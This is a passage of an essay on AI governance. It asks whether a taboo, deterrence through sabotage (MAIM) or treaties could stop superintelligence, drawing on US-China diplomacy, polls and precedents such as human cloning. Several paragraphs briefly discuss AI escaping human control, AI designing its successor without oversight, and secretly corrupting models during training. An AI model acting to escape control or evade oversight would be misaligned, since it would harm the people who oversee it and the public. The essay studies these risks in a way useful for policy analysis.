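Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence rather than self-restraint. They expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to sabotage the project, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter both sides from trying to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may arise anyway and proposing ways to make it safer, rather than calling for attacks.

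To carry out the threat, a state would first use spies and satellites, in place of inspectors, to look for signs of a dangerous project. If it found one, it would object, then perhaps disrupt the project with a cyberattack or secretly corrupt the model during training. If that failed, it could destroy data centres or cut off the supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, compares this with the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War.

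A state that could sabotage its rival would need to trust it less. In the worked example, stopping four in five of the rival's projects would cut *r* from 0.5 to 0.1, and the state's own threshold for building would fall from 22 to 10 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage could push states towards inspection, since a government might rather show a rival its data centre than have the rival attack it.

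Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals can't observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. He imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. That mistake might lead to a false accusation under a taboo, or to an attack and then retaliation if the United States relied on sabotage. Arnold also says that a state has a reason to attack first if it expects its rival to attack once the rival thinks that state is close to superintelligence.

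Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is a fair point against letting the race continue, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the proposal itself works only if outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. How much time they would have is disputed. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, fears that AI research without human involvement could be complete in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years.

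Critics also doubt that the threat would be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might fear a nuclear war more than a possible American superintelligence. Sabotage might also fail, because a determined state could move its data centres underground, spread the work over many sites or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research.

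Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a further criticism. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so one that badly wants superintelligence has little to lose by trying unless the saboteur threatens something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, since they argue that sabotage could be useful even if it failed to deter. It would slow the project down, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This helps against a project that takes years, but much less if one successful project is enough for catastrophe.

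Sabotage could also leave both sides worse off than an agreement. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country has an incentive to sabotage the other regardless of what the other does. The paper then considers repeated dealings and the possibility of pre-emptive attacks.

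A taboo and the threat of sabotage might support each other. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A state that attacked a data centre today would probably be seen as the wrongdoer. If most governments had condemned superintelligence first, the attacker could claim to be enforcing a shared rule, and fewer governments would object. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift in this direction as officials come to understand the danger.

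But sabotage would require more outside observation than a taboo does, because a saboteur needs to know which facility to attack, while governments can condemn superintelligence without knowing who is building it. A country that feared sabotage would also have a strong reason to hide its work, which would make it harder for others to see whether it was showing restraint. The two approaches would probably work best together if states accepted some transparency, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja eventually want.

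### What Washington and Beijing say and do

At the start of December 2026, the American government's policy was to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November, "We must stay ahead", and President Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump's officials now call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so his remark shows that he sees AI as a contest with one winner, but doesn't prove that he wants the superintelligence that campaigners fear. Trump also said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

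Xi talks more about control. When he visited the White House in September, he said that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is". But Xi did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, and his government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

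The American and Chinese governments are also preparing to use AI in war. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

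On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China may still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These controls restrain China by limiting its access to hardware rather than through shame. They may reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence first, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to think that the United States intends to build it first.

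Three days after the new restrictions, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific countries. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) that Bessent had announced a new AI dialogue between the two countries earlier that month.

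The agreement is informal, and VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader and vaguer version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained what counts as a major military action, how much a human would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

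An earlier understanding was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 understanding extends the principle to other military decisions, but the public knows its terms mainly from an American official's television interview.

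A promise to keep humans in charge might still contribute to a norm. Leaders of the two strongest AI powers have both said that humans should stay in charge, and a government that openly gave a machine command of an army would have to explain why. But rivals could hardly check the promise, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically involved. Liao warns that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way under the pressure of war.

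The understanding also concerns the use of AI, not its development. Either government could build a superintelligence and still keep the promise, as long as a human approved its major military actions. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies should keep working at the frontier.

A wider deal would need more than this. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, called in July for a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under its plan, companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly and share nearly everything except their model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, acknowledged that governments probably would not listen.

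## Can stigma attach to a technology people use every day?

Governments that hope to win an AI race are unlikely to be the first to condemn it, so campaigners may have to begin with AI developers, investors and voters. Many of these people use AI themselves. Mustard gas had almost no use in ordinary life, but office workers, students and doctors use AI every day, and some of the companies that sell it to them are also trying to build superintelligence.

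### The case for a moral backlash

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI more than regulation could. He expected people to turn against AI as it took their jobs, produced fake pornography of real people and helped criminals kill. People had already learned from science fiction to fear intelligent machines. If they came to see AI research as evil rather than just risky, the industry would start to lose things it needs.

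A stigmatized AI industry would lose recruits first. Miller expects contempt to hurt AI researchers badly because they are used to admiration, and they could move to respectable, well-paid work in fields such as cybersecurity. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too, and a large company might sell its AI laboratory to protect its share price. Miller thinks stigma spreads to those who deal with stigmatized people, so eventually even lawyers, banks and landlords might turn AI companies away.

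Miller also thinks a law against superintelligence would fail without stigma. Police officers would have to enforce it against rich and determined people, and he doubts they would unless they believed the law was morally right. Stigma would also help the police find violators, because friends and colleagues would want to report them.

He probably overstates how much laws depend on shame. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, though few people despised refrigerator makers. But the chemical manufacturers had substitutes to sell. A ban on superintelligence would deprive AI companies of much of the future business their investors are funding, so it would probably need more public anger behind it.

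### What Miller's critics say

Miller's critics think AI is too useful to become taboo. One of them compared it to a nuclear weapon that produces gold until it grows too large. Miller replies that the benefits of superintelligence are speculative, and that people who had come to see AI as evil would stop believing in them. Campaigners against landmines did change people's view of how useful mines were, but it is harder to persuade programmers that AI is useless when they already use it to do their work.

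The critic who made the nuclear comparison also pointed out that Miller's reasoning would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. Both kept growing despite years of alarm about the sex and violence in them.

A backlash could also be directed at something other than superintelligence. People angry about fake pornography may get a law against it, which would do nothing about superintelligence. In the American elections of November 2026, for example, voters in various communities decided on roughly 45 ballot measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Landes reports that the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and warns against reading the results as support for a ban on superintelligence.

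I expect campaigners to worry most about the objection that stigmatising AI too early could backfire. When a small group calls a common activity evil, onlookers have to decide whether the group or the majority is wrong, and they usually side with the majority. Disapproval seems to deter meat-eating in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but militant vegans elsewhere have often just annoyed people. Campaigners against superintelligence would also be vilifying the AI scientists and executives they rely on to make their warnings credible. The critic who made this argument would criticise chief executives but not their staff.

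Miller answers that most people are already worried about AI but don't know they are the majority. That answer works only if worried people are also ready to condemn.

### Everyday things that did become shameful

Daily use does not rule out stigma. In the mid-1960s about 42 per cent of American adults smoked, and now little more than a tenth do. Smokers lost standing as doctors showed that smoking harmed them and then that it harmed the people around them. An older example is sugar grown by slaves, which families all over Britain were putting in their tea when campaigners organised against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. In 1833 it abolished slavery in most of the empire, after agreeing to pay the slave owners £20 million.

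The campaigns against tobacco and the slave trade both took decades, and both had victims whom the public could see or read about. Tobacco companies remained profitable throughout. Britain used its navy to stop and search ships at sea rather than rely on shame to end the slave trade.

People are already developing taboos about AI, but mostly about manners. In *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider suggests that nobody should pass on a chatbot's answer unedited, give a chatbot a human name, or force employees to automate their own work. He thinks some of these taboos are already forming, and that people are likely to respond coldly to a love letter written by a chatbot. But a person can be embarrassed by such a letter without thinking less of the engineers who trained the chatbot.

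### Is human cloning a good comparison?

Max Tegmark's favourite precedent is human cloning. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he says that cloning people could have been extremely profitable, but scientists and the public decided after discussions in the 1970s that it was disgusting. It became stigmatised and eventually illegal, and he suggests that this worked, since people don't meet human clones on the street.

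The stigma against cloning came early, which made it easy to accept. Nobody in the 1970s had to give anything up, because nobody could clone an adult mammal until scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 likewise renounced gas shells that did not exist yet.

Scientists announced Dolly's birth in February 1997, and within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998. In 2001 Britain made placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Dozens of countries now ban human cloning. The United States still has no federal law specifically against cloning a person, though its drug regulator claims authority over any attempt and several states forbid it.

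Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but an attempt at a worldwide treaty failed because they could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. The taboo on cloning babies has apparently held anyway, without international inspectors, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes a taboo could restrain superintelligence.

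But scientists also have practical reasons to obey. A fertility doctor needs a licence, and a biologist needs grants, a laboratory, an ethics committee's approval and journals willing to publish the results. Someone who cloned a baby could lose them. Cloning is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born alive from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals have died young.

The profits from human cloning were probably never as large as Tegmark suggests. A clone takes as long to grow up as any other child, and most infertile couples have better options. Companies sell clones of pets and livestock, but this is a small business. A general who cloned his best soldier would wait about twenty years for a recruit who might not want to be a soldier. No government had reason to fear that a rival's clones would dominate it, so each could hold back without knowing what the others were doing.

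It is also unclear how anyone would detect a violation. A cloned child looks like any other child, and only a DNA comparison with the original would show that the child was a clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced that it had produced a cloned girl, but it never offered proof. There are probably no human clones, and a few secret ones would do the rest of the world little harm, whereas one secret superintelligence might be a catastrophe.

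### The He Jiankui case

The best test of this kind of restraint involved a related taboo against altering the genes of embryos that will become babies. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV.

He had recruited couples for the experiment the year before. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none of them alerted the public. The experiment became public only after the girls were born, and largely because he wanted credit for it. He had been preparing his own publicity when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found his entry in a Chinese register of medical trials and broke the news. Days later, he described the work at a conference in Hong Kong.

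More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China had no criminal law specifically against editing babies, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. A law that took effect in 2021 made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

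The taboo therefore failed to prevent the act, but it was strong enough that he was punished and few scientists defended him. Yet he was back in research soon after his release in 2022. Investors are also starting to test the taboo. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

A secret AI project might be exposed in the same way, because researchers like to publish their successes. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, for example, could not bear to wait any longer to share his mathematical proof. But He Jiankui acted on his own, and his government was willing to prosecute him. If the Chinese government had ordered his gene-editing experiment, there would have been no trial, and perhaps no announcement either.

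### Worried Americans

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show that Americans are uneasy about AI. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, polled voters on the Sanders and Casar bill within a week of its announcement, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Three larger polls covered AI in general, and their results appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and Labow's (2026) *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

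| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, released 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| YouGov for CBS, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development | Most would slow it, very few would stop it | CBS News |
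| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right | Labow |
| Ipsos for ABC and the *Washington Post*, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society, and for the respondent personally | Society: 57% bad, 42% good. Personally: 49% bad, 50% good | The Pulse of NH |

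The Data for Progress result comes closest to showing support for a prohibition, and 63 per cent of Republicans agreed. But the question combined a pause with a ban, so some respondents may have wanted only one. Wording also matters in polls about extinction, because it is much easier to agree that something could happen than that the risk is high. In the Ipsos poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. In a column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cites another poll in which 63 per cent believed the technology could destroy humanity.

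*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

None of these answers shows that Americans condemn the people who build AI, since someone can want a technology restricted without despising its makers. To measure stigma, pollsters would have to ask, for example, whether respondents would be ashamed if their daughter took a job at OpenAI. To look for a taboo, they could borrow the method of the nuclear surveys and ask whether people would still reject superintelligence if it were likely to cure cancer. If support for a ban fell sharply, people would be weighing harms and benefits, as many survey respondents did when they read about bombing Iran.

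### Researchers who leave and researchers who stay

Condemnation is easier to find inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies.

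These are the departures Miller hoped for, but they are few. Schwarz's job offers also suggest that a career at a leading laboratory is still an advantage. Some people who might have joined the industry probably stayed away because they thought the work was wrong, but nobody can count them.

Most researchers who worry about the dangers of AI stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but described the risk from present models as low. Researchers who stay despite such beliefs presumably think they can do more good inside the company than outside it. They may be right, but having conscientious staff makes the work look more respectable and the company harder to shame.

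After the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. The signers asked for a slower race but did not call the race shameful. Several chief executives soon endorsed the same idea, so signing carried little risk. The handful of employees who have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill went further, because the bill would criminalize part of their employers' business plan.

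Even the heads of AI laboratories can warn about AI without losing standing. In November, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in an essay that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the essay but observed, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. Wang's laboratory is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, a name the company probably wouldn't use if it were ashamed of pursuing superintelligence.

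If stigma does grow, it may drive out the researchers most sensitive to it, who are probably also the most careful and the most likely to report a violation. A laboratory that lost them might work more slowly but take greater risks.

### Money and prestige

AI companies still have many customers and admirers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and a month later Sam Altman said he expected the company's annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. The American government is also a customer. In September 2026 it launched America.gov, a website that uses Google's and xAI's models to answer people's questions about public services, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

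Investors seem undeterred by talk of extinction. Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its stock market prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Unlike a tobacco company's warning about lawsuits, which reveals a weakness, this warning may also signal to investors how powerful the product is.

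Political leaders still want to be seen with these companies, which would be embarrassing if there were a taboo. On 29 September, at the height of the public alarm, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House.

Many people have a financial reason to resist a stigma on AI. Employees hold shares in AI companies, pension funds invest in chipmakers, and towns collect taxes from data centres. Hardly anyone's retirement depended on landmines when campaigners attacked them. The slave trade did have wealthy defenders, and campaigners took decades to defeat them.

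### Could people condemn superintelligence and keep their chatbots?

The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence only, and polls suggest that many people would accept a distinction between superintelligence and other AI. Half of Americans think AI is good for them personally, while about two-thirds support a proposal that includes a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Cloning shows that a taboo can attach to just one use of a technique. The technique that produced Dolly also produces cloned cattle and cells for medical research, often with the same instruments. In January 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had used it to clone monkeys, which made human cloning look more feasible, but no one is known to have cloned a person. The taboo holds partly because a doctor would have to break it deliberately, by placing a cloned embryo in a womb.

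AI developers have no equivalent step. A researcher who makes training more efficient improves next year's chatbot and also brings superintelligence closer, perhaps without intending to. She uses the same chips for both, and chatbot subscriptions help pay for them. If stigma spreads by contact, as Miller thinks, it would be hard to keep it from spreading to the chatbot. People who refuse to stigmatize the chatbot may have trouble stigmatizing the researcher.

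One way to separate the two is to look at how companies use their computing power. Thayer cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of it to run their systems for users. He wants each of them to commit at least 75 per cent to serving businesses, scientists and the public, and he says Meta has already pledged to devote most of its computing to serving people. Such a commitment would give campaigners something definite to praise or condemn. But a company could still build a dangerous successor with the remaining quarter, especially as its total computing power grew. Outsiders also can't see how a data centre divides its work, so Thayer would have evaluators inside the companies check it, which is a form of inspection.

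Stigma might attach more easily to letting AI design its successor without human oversight, because users would lose nothing they already have. But only insiders could tell whether it was happening.

### What happened to the word

Campaigners also need a name for what they condemn, and in 2026 they partly lost the term "AI" when Trump signed an executive order banning it in favour of "SI". He had complained about the word "artificial" at an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that he asked his followers online to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65 per cent of the more than 50,000 voters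 preferred "super".

A week after the speech, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The executive order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, though only Congress could enact it.

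The order doesn't bind private companies and has no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Trump has gone further in public. The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that he wrote on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". It also reports that Meta and Elon Musk were already using the new one. On 28 November, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), he announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, but he did not say for whom.

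Trump wanted a more flattering name for an unpopular technology. He probably didn't choose the word to frustrate campaigners, since he complained about "artificial" before both the October 2025 statement and the bill, but it may frustrate them anyway.

The confusion has already reached the press. VOA used "SI" for AI in general in an article that also quoted Representative Ansari's call to ban "artificial superintelligence". Common Dreams had to explain that Wang's "superintelligence" was not Trump's new word for AI. Thayer's column cites a poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence, then moves to the claim that "SI" could help cure cancer. He means different things by the two terms, but a reader could easily conclude that the public wants to halt the technology that could help cure cancer.

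A stigma needs a stable label so that people know they are condemning the same thing. When a newspaper reports that a country has used poison gas, readers can react without needing a definition. If "superintelligence" can mean either a spam filter or a machine that outperforms all of humanity, a company accused of building it can truthfully say that other companies build it too. Pollsters will also find it harder to tell whether opposition is growing, because people answering in 2027 may have something different in mind from people who answered in 2025.

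By 2002 the word "cloning" had such a bad reputation that three prominent American scientists published an appeal in *Science* titled "Please Don't Call It Cloning!" They wanted medical research on cloned cells to have another name, so that it would escape the stigma on cloned babies. Trump, by contrast, is moving ordinary AI into the category that campaigners want to stigmatise. This suggests that "superintelligence" had little stigma to begin with, and AI companies had already been using the word as a boast for years.

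The new usage may not last. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne and doubts that the public will adopt it. It could backfire on Trump if people who dislike data centres and job losses come to dislike "super intelligence" as well. For now, campaigners can say "artificial superintelligence", as Sanders and Casar do in the name of their bill, though only one extra word would distinguish what they want to ban from what the president wants to celebrate.

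## Would a taboo push development into secret state programmes?

A taboo could make trying to build superintelligence as shameful as trying to clone a baby, and companies could drop the goal while still selling chatbots. Some critics of a ban think others would then continue in secret. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay against the October 2025 statement, predicts that research would move from the West to China, to states such as North Korea and Iran, and to criminal groups. It adapts a slogan about guns to argue that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. The author also believes that humanity has a duty to create superintelligent successors, and so would oppose a ban even if it did not displace any research.

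This displacement argument holds only if five things happen: public laboratories stop, governments still want what the laboratories were building, some government takes over their staff and chips, it keeps the work hidden, and the hidden work is more dangerous than the public work it replaces. If each were 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Having many governments makes the outcome more likely, because only one of them would have to do this.

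### Would companies stop while governments carried on?

No leading company has stopped developing frontier AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei's proposals of 30 November also included giving the government power to block training runs and releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford to follow such rules. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, no new law had passed.

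A taboo might also stop companies only partly. A company under moderate stigma would probably keep its researchers and rename their project. Little development would then move into secret state programmes, since a government could keep buying the company's products and would have less reason to start its own laboratory.

The argument also assumes that a taboo would shame engineers and investors but not the officials who direct armies and intelligence agencies. Such a selective taboo would be unusual. Sweden, for example, gave up on nuclear weapons and did not then build them in secret. But a taboo could easily affect companies first, because campaigners can boycott a company or embarrass its staff. Governments might still want superintelligence for years after companies had given it up.

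### What governments are known to be doing

The American government wants frontier AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memorandum assumes, without argument, that there is an AI arms race. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public has seen only part of the policy.

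So far the armed forces seem to get their AI mostly from companies. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for records of these arrangements, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the Pentagon works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a leading role in a voluntary programme for testing companies' models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

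Some of this cooperation is secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes undisclosed safety measures that the White House and AI companies were preparing in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Members of Congress complained that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc".

Other American programmes are less secretive than their names suggest. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, together with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force is a coordinating body rather than a laboratory, and its remit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп оголосив про створення у США Сил суперінтелекту*, covers the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical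 infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, an interview sponsored by a government contractor, discusses the Energy Department's Genesis Mission as support for scientific research.

Outsiders know less about China. Mindplex refers to Chinese "stealth state projects" but gives no evidence that they exist. The state-backed institutes that foreigners can follow, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, publish papers and release models, and China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek. Clayton has said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have "significant technical capability". That may be true even if none of them is running a secret superintelligence project.

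There is no public evidence that either government is training its own frontier model in secret. This is only weak evidence that neither is, because a well-run secret project would leave little public evidence. But it suggests that governments have found it convenient to let companies pay for the research and then to buy the results from them. A taboo that stopped the companies would end that arrangement.

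### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI plan, raised a related problem in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that speculation can't establish whether a superintelligence is safe. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of one and test it under constraints. Under a ban, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do this, giving it a monopoly. He thought the group might become "a global governmental cartel of some kind", which could also be dangerous.

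Ball's nightmare is a society in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else is nearly powerless. He said that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this more likely, but he did not predict secret state programmes. He also doubted that countries would cooperate enough for a ban to work, and thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not. He said that losing the AI race to China would be bad, but not the worst outcome he could imagine.

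Tegmark replied that a law could require companies to show independent experts that they could keep a powerful system under control, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. The law would not need to define superintelligence or forbid all work on it. He expected that nobody could yet meet this requirement for superintelligence, and said he would be happy to wait 20 years.

Ball's objection does apply to the October 2025 statement, because the statement requires a scientific consensus on safety, and scientists may need experiments to reach one. A sanctioned group could at least work in public and admit outside critics, but it could also provide cover for a secret programme. A government could call its project safety research, just as the Soviet Union called its germ weapons work defensive, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

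A takeover might begin when a company reports a dangerous model to the government. Ball also said that if a company's model seemed able to overthrow the American government, the company would probably not release it and would tell the government. That might be the responsible thing to do, but officials would then know that the model existed and might decide to keep it for themselves.

### Who feels the stigma?

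Stigma probably affects open societies more than closed ones. American AI researchers read newspapers that criticise them, and they can resign and explain why on television. In a closed state, officials can keep foreign criticism away from researchers, or tell them that the critics want to weaken their country.

In March 1950 a peace movement backed by the Soviet Union launched the Stockholm Appeal, which called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons. Soviet citizens signed it in enormous numbers, though their government had tested its first bomb seven months before the launch and was building more. The government could encourage a taboo that embarrassed the United States without facing any campaign against its own bombs at home.

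Governments can protect scientists from stigma to some extent by paying them, honouring them, keeping their names secret and telling them they are defending the country. A researcher who would be ashamed to build superintelligence for a company's shareholders might agree to do so to stop an enemy from building it first. This works in democracies too. The United States has hidden large military programmes from its own public, including an attack aircraft that flew for seven years before the Pentagon admitted it existed.

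But closed states may have their own reasons to stop. Tegmark argued that the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to let a company build something that could overthrow it. He said Elon Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China instead of them. The officials apparently looked glum, and Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is second-hand, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms the year before. A party that fears losing control to a company's AI might also still want a superintelligence of its own, if it thought its engineers could control it.

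The stigma isn't purely Western either. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the October 2025 statement. This means that a Chinese executive thought he could publicly support a ban, though one signature doesn't show that Chinese engineers would feel ashamed.

The difference between open and closed societies matters most if only one side stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower. When the follower keeps racing, some rules that slow the leader make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total risk of one, because the follower can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. A taboo that restrained Washington but not Beijing could leave everyone worse off.

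### Could a government take over the people and chips?

A government could take over an AI company without using force. It could offer contracts to a laboratory that had lost its investors, hire researchers who had lost their jobs, and buy chips that companies no longer needed. In an emergency, it might seize the chips.

Strong condemnation of AI can lead people to call for state control of it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a journalist calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, argues that it can't be left to oligarchs, and calls for the state to own the companies. Campaigners against landmines, by contrast, wanted governments to give up the weapon. Others oppose any state control of AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people have called for central control during every major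 technological revolution, usually in the name of safety or security.

Some researchers would refuse to move to a secret state programme, especially those who had left the industry because of the stigma. Others might be easier to recruit than campaigners expect. Many physicists who built the atomic bomb disliked the idea but feared that Germany would build one first.

### What the atomic projects kept secret

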